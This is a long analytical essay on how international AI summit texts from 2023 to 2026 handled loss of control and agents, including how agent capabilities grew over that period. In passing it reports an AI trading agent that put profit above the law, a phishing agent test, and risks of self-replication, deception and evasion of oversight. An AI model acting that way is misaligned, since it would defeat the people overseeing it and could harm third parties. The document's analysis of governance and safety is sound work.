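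British ministers described the outcome more strongly. They told Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and had committed to letting the institute test models before release. According to Perrigo, Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed from the June promise. He also did not say whether governments would receive the models' weights or only access through an interface. This matters for testing agents because a tester can add a scaffold through an interface, but having the weights gives much more freedom to fine-tune a model and find out what it could do after further training.

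In February 2024 Hogarth announced that testing before release had begun on "models from leading AI companies". That spring, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, one of the Taskforce's partners, wrote in its newsletter that the story suggested the commitments had "fallen through". In May AISI confirmed that it had tested one frontier model before release, without naming it, and reported "real engagement" from the companies. This is consistent with Politico's account, but outsiders could not verify that account because neither the companies nor AISI said much about unreleased models.

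Access improved later, although the institute had no legal power to demand it. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward voluntarily. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

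## What did countries agree about control at Bletchley?

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most advanced AI might cause problems of control, but did not explain how or mention agents. The summaries of the summit's discussions described the danger in more detail. Ministers wrote about agents in a joint statement in Seoul six months later, but governments left agents out again at the next two summits.

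### What the signatories wrote about control

The word "control" appears twice in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories first named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as the two sources of "substantial risks" from frontier AI. Later they asked developers for plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". They also mentioned "appropriate human oversight" once, in a long list of subjects that included bias, privacy and transparency.

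The word "unintended" separates these problems from misuse. DSIT had said that people could lose control of an AI system if a terrorist gave it the goal of preserving itself, but under the Declaration that would probably count as misuse.

"Issues of control" is broader than "loss of control", the term used in the UK government's scope paper for the summit, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The broader phrase could cover a system that evades shutdown, a hospital program whose recommendations nobody can predict, or a supermarket whose staff no longer know how to order stock.

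"Alignment with human intent" refers to the cause, a system doing something people did not intend. The signatories did not specify whose intent they meant. In Apollo Research's simulation, the company wanted its trading agent to make money and obey the law, and the agent put making money ahead of obeying the law. Read loosely, the phrase also covers an agent that keeps reopening a train company's home page, since its user intended something else.

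The signatories said one reason for these risks is that people do not fully understand the models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict. DSIT had argued that a system would pose a risk to human control only if it had both the capability to reduce that control and a disposition to do so, but the Declaration covers only capabilities.

The signatories were "especially concerned" about both misuse and control risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Misuse is easy to picture in both fields. Cybersecurity is the better example of a control risk, because DSIT had named hacking as one way a system might reduce human control. An equivalent in biotechnology is harder to imagine, so the signatories probably chose these examples mainly with misuse in mind. They treated disinformation separately, as a risk that frontier AI might amplify.

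The signatories then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers failures of control as well as attacks. But they wrote only that there was "potential" for such harm, so no government committed itself to a view of how likely it was. They did not use the word "existential", although Sunak and three company heads had done so in May.

The Declaration does not contain the words "agent", "autonomous" or "autonomy". It also does not mention self-copying or a model's use of tools. All seven G7 governments signed it, two days after they had included both subjects in their code of conduct for developers.

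### What the signatories asked of developers and of themselves

The signatories wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

It is unclear whether the Declaration's phrase "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" covers people who build scaffolds. The Declaration defines frontier AI in terms of models, and the developer of AutoGPT did not make a model. But the developer did add to what GPT-4 could do, so the phrase might apply. The signatories also wrote that safety matters "across the AI lifecycle", which would include changes people make after a model's release. The text gives some support for regulating scaffolds but does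 not require it.

The Declaration is not binding, sets no penalties and creates no body to check compliance. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, while accepting that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The only date they set was for another meeting in 2024.

The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, counted 29 signatories because it included the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

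### What negotiators took out

A British government draft dated 16 October, two weeks before the summit, described loss of control much more directly. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report that Fortune published, quoted from it.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
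| What a control problem is | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | Issues "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the passages Bloomberg quoted but not in the final text. Negotiators mostly replaced it with "harmful" or a similar word. These changes were small, and negotiators kept the word "catastrophic".

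The change to the second row matters more. The draft's wording is almost the same as DSIT's description of active loss of control in its discussion paper, published on 25 October, the day by which officials had hoped to settle the Declaration. The idea of AI systems that seek influence therefore stayed in the British government's own paper but not in the Declaration.

### Why was the agreed text vaguer?

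Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's personal representative, said in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, that Bletchley had two layers, a global one and one among Western countries. He said the organisers had expected the global layer to be "thin" from the first day. Its purpose was to start a dialogue with China while that was possible. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, likewise attributed the lack of firm commitments to a compromise between rivals with different legal systems.

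Neither account identifies who objected to the clause about AI systems seeking influence, so the rest of the explanation is inference.

Most of the evidence suggests that China was not responsible, though it is an obvious suspect. Its own October initiative called for AI to remain under human control. Clifford was surprised to find that the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, was already discussing "autonomous replication" and sorting risks much as Western safety researchers did. Meyer mentions a Financial Times report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a call for stricter measures than the Declaration contained. Academics do not negotiate for their government, but the idea was at least familiar in Beijing.

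Other governments had been sceptical of the subject. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on an online forum for effective altruists, an Australian contributor recalled a public meeting about AI regulation in August 2023, where a senior adviser to the industry department compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia at Bletchley, had written a newspaper article in June dismissing concerns about catastrophic risk. This is one campaigner's recollection, but it shows how far some signatories may have had to change their position.

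Such a government would have found the final wording much easier to accept than the draft. It could agree that control might fail without agreeing that a machine might try to take control, an idea that DSIT itself had called "hotly disputed".

The form of the document probably mattered as well. DSIT could set out a disputed idea, cite people on both sides and leave the question open, but every party to a joint statement has to accept every sentence. If each of the 29 parties independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a particular clause, the clause would have about a 23% chance of being accepted by all of them (0.95²⁹).

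### How readers judged it

Researchers who worried about advanced AI were fairly pleased. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, called the declaration "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He welcomed the consensus that harm could be catastrophic and the emphasis on developers' responsibility. A contributor to the effective altruism forum graded the wording "maybe B+", noting that it did not allude to an AI takeover, and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that signed.

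Others found little substance in the Declaration. An article published that month by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the Declaration "relatively thin on detail" and made the same complaint about the later testing agreement between a group of Western governments and American technology companies.

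Nobody could enforce the Declaration or test a system against it, as its critics said, but the organisers had never expected a detailed text from so many countries. It is fairer to judge the Declaration by whether agreeing on the subject made it easier to agree on the details later. The texts from the following summits provide evidence on this.

### The roundtable on loss of control

Delegates held eight roundtable discussions on the same day, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each. The government discussed the summaries with the session chairs and published them as host of the summit, not as British policy. No country signed them, which may be why they are more specific than the Declaration.

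Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, chaired the session on loss of control. According to the summary, current AI systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they did nothing until a person prompted them, were usually bad at working through a long plan, and could do little outside the computer. Future models would probably improve in all three respects.

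These are the differences between a model that answers questions and an agent, although the word "agent" does not occur in any of the eight summaries. DSIT had published its account of agents a week earlier, and the two do not match exactly:

| Roundtable's reason | Agents in late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Systems need human prompting | A user could type a goal into AutoGPT once, and the scaffold wrote every later prompt |
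| They generally fail to plan over time | Agents got stuck in loops, failed at crucial steps and struggled with most tasks |
| They have limited ability to act | Scaffolds let agents browse the web and run code, but not reliably |

The second reason was the strongest, and DSIT's paper and the ARC Evals tests both support it. The first was true of a model on its own and, in a sense, of AutoGPT's default mode, but not of its continuous mode. The third depended on what people connected to a model, which they could change in an afternoon.

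If the roundtable's reasoning was sound, control in 2023 depended mainly on agents being incompetent. The summary attributed later improvement to "future models" and left out DSIT's point that better scaffolds could improve existing ones.

The participants thought current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems able to "substantially evade human oversight and control". They also found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems. That phrase comes almost word for word from Annex A, so whoever drafted the summary had probably read it.

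According to the summary, greater restrictions on "some aspects of frontier AI development", or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while safety research continued. The summary does not specify which aspects, how long a pause might last or what would trigger it. It adds that such measures would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from evading them. The Declaration contains no similar proposal, and the summary does not record how many participants supported the idea.

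The session also covered passive loss of control. The summary refers to decisions that people should not hand to AI systems at all, and to the need to avoid over-reliance on them. It recommends rigorous tests in secure environments and more research into how control might be lost.

### Other discussions that bore on agents

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances. According to its summary, future models "will also be able to connect to other systems", and so many combinations are possible that it is hard to predict the results before release. DSIT had used similar reasoning to argue that people would find abilities that developers had missed. With ten tools to choose from, a user can give a model 1,024 different sets of tools (2¹⁰), even without varying the prompts or memory. People had been connecting GPT-4 to other systems since the spring,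 although the summary described this as a future ability.

The same summary warned that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. This makes the problem of combinations worse, because someone may discover a dangerous combination years later.

Two other sessions touched on agents indirectly. The session on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called for evaluations that "handle workflows, not just static datasets". ARC Evals had criticised multiple-choice tests on nearly the same grounds. The session on science, chaired by Angela McLean, the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, called for developers to build in "non-removable off switches". Experts consulted for Annex A had disagreed about whether a reliable off switch was possible, and the summary does not explain how to make one.

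The next day the UK government published its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which reported that participants found potential harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Ministers repeated this in a statement to Parliament a week later.

This is stronger than anything the countries had signed. In the Declaration they said that understanding the risks was urgent, and participants in the session on loss of control had judged current systems fairly easy to control. According to the overview, participants had "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and some suggested that harms to democracy, human rights and equality might themselves be urgent threats.

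The overview also lists proposals for later summits:

- Governments might presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, at least above certain levels of capability.
- They might test models early in training as well as before and after release.
- They might set limits on how often a machine could "fail or surprise".
- Any AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch", because some risks depend on where people use a model.

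The last proposal suits agents well, because it concerns a system's setting and connections as well as the model.

### Agents enter the text at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They recognised that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a system might do this by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation". They also called for more data on the risks from systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities".

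The ministers had moved much closer to the British papers of 2023. Their phrase "capability or propensity" matches DSIT's distinction between capabilities and disposition. They also referred to autonomous replication and adaptation, the term ARC Evals used for its tests, so an evaluator could now work out what to test from an agreed text. When judging risk, they considered "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated" relevant, and a scaffold is part of such a system.

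The ministers' concern about replication covered only copying "without explicit human approval or permission". ARC Evals had also been concerned about criminals deliberately releasing a self-copying agent. That wording would not cover such an agent, because it would have a human's permission, although the ministers also wanted to prevent misuse.

China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign the Seoul statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. China's absence does not seem enough to explain why the wording became possible. Chinese researchers already used these terms, and the signatories included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as well as close Western allies. The signatories also had more to draw on by then, including an interim edition of the scientific report that countries had welcomed at Bletchley. However, Clifford had wondered whether even the thin Bletchley text would have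 been possible by that May, because Chinese developers were gaining confidence and might see less reason to engage.

The Seoul text was not binding either. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which participants issued in Paris in February 2025, does not include those thresholds. The participants commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies and governments had made there, but did not mention agents, autonomy, human control or oversight. Their priorities included access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Business Standard (2025) reported that China signed, but the United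 States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had started the summits.

The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) issued in New Delhi a year later has the support of 87 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. It does not contain the words "agent", "autonomy" or "control", or even "risk" or "safety". The closest passage is about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and praises voluntary measures by industry.

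| Summit text | Human control or oversight | Agents | Self-copying | China | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | No | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | No | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | No | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |

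Differences in membership cannot explain the whole pattern. The Paris participants, without Britain and America, wrote nothing about control. The New Delhi participants wrote nothing about it either, although they included Britain, America and China, which had all agreed to a sentence on control at Bletchley. The hosts' priorities are a more likely cause. Britain called its meeting a safety summit and limited it to two kinds of risk. France and India, which chaired the Paris summit together, covered a much wider range of subjects, and India built the New Delhi summit around economic and social development.

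Governments dropped the subject while, by METR's measure, agents were moving from software tasks of minutes to tasks of hours.

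## Did governments treat scaffolded agents as a near-term danger?

Mostly they did not. In 2023 British officials treated scaffolded agents as a weak technology that might become dangerous at some unspecified later date. But some of them gave good reasons to expect agents to improve quickly, and wanted work on the risks to start at once. Other governments did not write about agents as such.

The table compares six texts from the autumn of 2023.

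| Text | Agents named? | Agents in 2023 | When they might become dangerous | What would have to change first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | Yes, with AutoGPT as the example | Struggled with most tasks but could do some new ones | No date; advanced agents possible "in the not too distant future", though experts disagreed | Better planning and self-correction, perhaps cheaply and with existing models; for loss of control, also a tendency to resist people and access to important systems |
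| Annex A | Yes, AutoGPT and LangChain | Did a small range of basic tasks and often got stuck in loops | No date; one scenario has very capable agents in the late 2020s | Six advances, including memory and self-correction, after "substantial research" |
| Annex B | No | Not covered | No date; fully automated hacking "unlikely" by 2025 | Not covered |
| Taskforce progress reports | No, though one partner tested agents | Not covered | No date; a jump in the ability of models possible in early 2024 | New models |
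| Bletchley Declaration | No | Not covered | No date; "potential" for catastrophic harm | Not covered |
| Roundtable on loss of control | No, though it covered the abilities that make an agent | AI systems needed prompting, planned badly and were fairly easy to control | Unclear whether they ever would | Future models that plan and act better |

Only two of the six texts name agents. The texts also differ about where better agents would come from. Hogarth and the roundtable's participants expected them to come from new models, and GO-Science expected them to come from further research. DSIT thought people could also get much better agents out of models that already existed, so only its discussion paper gives a reason to worry about scaffolds in particular.

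### Did agents exist, were they dangerous, and would they soon be?

The phishing agent that ARC Evals tested shows why each of these three questions needs its own evidence. The agent existed, since the researchers had a record of more than a hundred of its actions. It was not dangerous, because it researched the wrong person and made an unconvincing login page. Whether it would soon be dangerous depended on how quickly somebody could correct those faults, which a single test could not show.

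Officials had almost none of the repeated measurements needed to judge how soon agents might become dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute says it began testing frontier systems in November 2023, the month of the summit. DSIT could cite rapid progress in language models, but not results from successive agents attempting the same tasks each year.

No government claimed in writing that agents were dangerous in 2023, though officials did write about the current risk of people misusing models. According to the UK government's summary of the roundtable on misuse, participants concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, and they called for "global and decisive action now". They were concerned with models that help an attacker and did not discuss agents that carry out attacks themselves.

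DSIT's discussion paper introduced AutoGPT in its chapter on capabilities. It later reported the fear that a loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", but that fear was about much more advanced agents, which might exceed human experts at political strategy or weapons design.

CSIS also described loss of control as a concern about future models, which might become much better at making decisions and acting in the physical world, and might develop their own goals. It cited a July 2023 blog post in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that nobody had a solution for controlling "a potentially superintelligent AI". A month later, ARC Evals reported that agents running on OpenAI's best model could not find the names and email addresses of two new employees.

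### The case for "near-term"

Most of the evidence for this reading is in the UK government's discussion paper. If existing models can be improved cheaply, as the paper argues, governments would get less warning of new dangers. DSIT put the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to rise to hundreds of millions or more. Few companies can spend that much, so officials could hope to hear about each new model in advance. But a programmer can publish a scaffold without telling anyone. If a better scaffold could make an existing model dangerous, officials might first learn of the danger from an attack.

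As its clearest example of a dangerous agent, DSIT wrote that frontier AI might lead to systems that "perform their own cyberattacks autonomously". It expected AI to replace some of the human effort in an attack and to act too fast for human defenders. It also thought defence might lag behind attack "in the short term", because finding and repairing flaws might require much more capable AI than existed at the time.

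DSIT gave no date for autonomous attacks, but it discussed them under misuse, without the warnings about controversy that it repeated throughout its chapter on loss of control. Autonomous hacking was a fairly obvious extension of what criminals were already doing with language models, so DSIT had less need to persuade readers that it was possible.

DSIT also thought that AI might speed up its own development. Models were already helping researchers write code and create training data. If AI automated more of the research, very capable systems might arrive sooner than expected, leaving "less time to prepare".

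Some officials expected progress within months. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report that in the first half of 2024, a few companies would probably finish training models that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities". In the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science reported that developers were expected to release systems with better planning and memory by the end of 2023, about ten weeks after the paper came out. Planning and memory were two of the six advances that agents needed, yet GO-Science wrote in its section on agents that more capable ones would take substantial research. Both statements could be true if the coming systems were only a little better, but the section on planning implies a much shorter wait than the section on agents.

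Participants in the roundtable on loss of control raised the idea of a pause and thought "more substantive action in the near term" might be suitable, although they were unsure whether the danger would ever arise. Another session, chaired by British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan, concluded that companies needed better safety policies in "months, not years".

### The case for "later"

Every official text that assessed the agents of 2023, or the AI systems behind them, called them weak. GO-Science's phrase "substantial research" is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long improvement would take. Of the eight kinds of risk that GO-Science listed for future frontier AI, only one was an autonomous model escaping human control and then doing harm. Most of the others, such as biased decisions, over-reliance and new abilities for malicious people, do not require an agent.

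The UK government's Annex B covers only the period to 2025, so it would presumably have included agents if officials had expected them to be dangerous by then. It says that companies would almost certainly release larger and better language models, but that it was uncertain how far this would lead to "significantly improved practical applications" in that period.

The signatories could have agreed to every sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, even if nobody had built agents such as AutoGPT, because a chatbot that helps a hacker or a medical program that behaves in unintended ways would have been reason enough. They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks because of the fast and uncertain pace of change and the growth of investment.

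In the introduction to the discussion paper, DSIT also wrote that "the overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which would permanently deny people its benefits. It said it discussed the other risks to prompt action against them, so that people could enjoy those benefits in full. Officials who thought dangerous agents were close would probably not have put public trust first.

The British government's actions also fit this reading. The government set up an institute to test models but did not propose a law, as Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). She thought the roundtable summaries showed a strong need for regulation in the UK, whereas Sunak had argued that it was too early to legislate.

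The two readings conflict less if the date of the danger is separated from the date when work must start. If dangerous agents were five years away and a government needed four years to hire researchers, design tests and pass a law, an official could reasonably call the work urgent even if the danger was distant. DSIT came close to this position when it wrote that the government was being proactive "rather than waiting" for risks to occur.

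On balance, officials treated loss of control to agents as a later danger that might never come. They treated autonomous cyberattacks as closer but still in the future, and only preparation as a near-term matter.

### Did the texts say too much about future risks, or too little?

Civil society groups criticised the British approach in an open letter that Connected by Data helped to coordinate. They said the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most. They also wrote, in a passage that UNI Global Union quotes, that the harms of AI "are not distant" for millions of people.

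Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, attended both days of the summit as a civil society representative and spoke to ministers and company heads on the second. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she warned against "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" and argued that these companies had grown powerful through a business model that had already seriously harmed privacy and safety. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, wrote in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming.

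The government mainly replied that other processes already covered present harms, which the signatories had reason to doubt. But the critics had a stronger case against the summit's agenda than against the papers. DSIT's discussion paper has a chapter on societal harms, including bias, job losses and false information. It also covers Kak's subject, the concentration of power. DSIT warned that a few companies might come to dominate AI because of high costs and an early lead that could grow, and that this could weaken competition and make surveillance and manipulation more likely. But DSIT listed concentration of power mainly as a condition that makes other risks worse, while Kak treated it as the central problem.

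The roundtables also covered more than the letter had predicted. One of the eight was about loss of control and another about AI in society. The summary of the session on society called existing frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Its participants used the language of the extinction debate to describe harms they thought were already happening.

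GO-Science argued that measures against today's risks would also help with some of tomorrow's. For example, if a company uses an agent to screen job applications, a rejected applicant needs a record of what the agent did, limits on which files it can open, and a person who can overrule it. The same measures would help if a later agent started to act against the company's wishes. They would not be enough against a system that could deceive its overseers, so the argument supports working on present harms, but research on loss of control is still needed.

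Others rejected the claim that the concerns were speculative. The Gradient Institute wrote that "evidence and science" supported the concerns behind the summit. It cited models that could help people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a growing body of work suggesting that models could evade human control through deception. The evidence it cited on deception was weaker than its conclusion implies. DSIT had reviewed similar research and found only basic abilities, which did not yet pose a significant risk.

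People worried about advanced AI complained before the summit that the government had said too little about existential risk. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a post on an online forum, called it "a shame" that the Taskforce and the summit did not address the subject. The post noted only brief mentions of biological risks and hints that delegates might discuss losing control of AI. This was a fair criticism of Hogarth's first report, which used "catastrophic" only to describe the work of ARC Evals, but it was less true after October, when DSIT gave loss of control its own chapter.

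Another forum post, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI*, said the discussion paper looked like "a pretty good primer on AI risk". The post's writer had only skimmed the paper but correctly noticed that it often described catastrophic risk as a controversial subject. In a short chapter, DSIT called the risk or its likelihood "contested", "controversial" (twice) and "hotly disputed".

DSIT told readers many times that experts disagreed about loss of control, but seldom explained which step in the argument they disputed. Experts did disagree, so DSIT could defend each caveat, but the repetition may have misled officials. A minister could easily have taken "controversial" to mean "unlikely", although a statement can be both controversial and well supported.

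The Bletchley Declaration drew a similar complaint in the forum discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, where a contributor who admired the list of signatories hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

Civil society groups objected to how the government had used the summit's limited time, while people worried about advanced AI objected to how little the texts committed anyone to. These criticisms were partly about different things, so both could be right, and on agents they largely were. Loss of control was one of the summit's two main subjects, but the countries at Bletchley did not agree on a single sentence about agents, the kind of system most likely to cause it.

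### How quickly did agents improve?

Researchers now often measure agents by task length, the time a human expert would need to do the task. METR reports the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a success rate of about 50%. AISI usually reports how often models complete tasks of a given length.

| Date | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Length of cyber tasks that models completed half the time (AISI) | Less than 10 minutes |
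| Late 2023 | Success on software tasks of an hour or more (AISI) | Less than 5% |
| March 2024 | Length of software tasks that models completed half the time (METR) | About 4 minutes |
| Mid-2025 | Success on software tasks of an hour or more (AISI) | More than 40% |
| Mid-2025 | Length of cyber tasks that models completed half the time (AISI) | More than an hour |
| February 2026 | Length of software tasks that models completed half the time (METR) | About 12 hours |
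| March 2026 | Success on research tasks of two to four hours (OpenAI) | 23% |
| October 2026 | Success on research tasks of two to four hours (OpenAI) | 46% |

In less than two years, agents went from almost never finishing hour-long software tasks to finishing two in five, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete doubled at least every eight months or so. It also cites METR research that found the same broad trend in mathematics, competitive programming and operating computers through the screen.

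METR's figure for the length of tasks agents could manage rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months. According to Bengio and colleagues, the average doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. At that rate, the figure would have reached only about 40 minutes (4 × 2^(23/7)). Even officials who had known the long-run trend and extended it would have greatly underestimated agents' progress.

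The OpenAI figures come from its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed doubled in seven months. It varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

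These shares look low beside METR's 12 hours. One likely reason is that a test comes with a clear goal and everything needed to reach it, whereas a real job depends on knowing the company's systems and habits. In 2023, the UK government's discussion paper listed this "lack of detailed context" among the limitations of frontier AI. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% could understate the progress if they give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, or overstate it if they have learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

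### Which judgements of 2023 lasted?

DSIT's description of agents as struggling with most tasks was still accurate in April 2024, when AISI's agents completed none of the long software tasks. By mid-2025, about 20 months after the discussion paper, it was out of date for software tasks of around an hour, and by February 2026 for much longer ones. It stayed accurate longer for work that depends on detailed knowledge of one organisation.

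GO-Science was right that capable agents would need substantial research to improve their planning and self-correction. Developers did that research in about two years, whereas a reader of the scenarios might have assumed it would take the rest of the decade. The expectation that systems with better planning and memory would appear before 2024 was too early, at least for agents, which still failed to correct their early mistakes in spring 2024.

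Hogarth forecast that models would take a significant jump in early 2024. The forecast is hard to check because he was writing about models in general and about when companies would finish training them. Agents showed little sign of a jump then. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. By late 2025 they completed half, and one model had completed some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. The big improvements came later than an official planning around Hogarth's date would have expected.

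The judgement in Annex B that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 held for the whole period. In late 2025, AISI was still reporting that models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. It had set up a computer network with nine goals to reach in sequence, and published results for the first three. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but seldom managed the other two.

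By May 2026, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A simulation is easier than attacking a well-defended company, and hacking involves more than attacking a single network. Even so, about two and a half years after the discussion paper, agents had reached what DSIT described as a future possibility.

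The roundtable's reasons for judging the AI systems of the time relatively easy to control mostly no longer apply. Agents can now work for long periods on one instruction, carry out plans and take actions with real effects. AISI found that people were increasingly entrusting them with high-stakes jobs such as transferring assets. By late 2025, it had still seen no model try to copy itself or deliberately underperform in a test unless someone prompted it to. Agents may still have been fairly easy to control at that point, but no longer because they were incompetent.

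DSIT was right that AI research was mostly not automated in 2023. Three years later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. DSIT had linked this kind of automation to faster progress and less time to prepare. In Annex A, GO-Science also suggested that using AI to produce training data could be a first step towards self-improvement. In one of its scenarios for 2030, people worry that a system could train itself.
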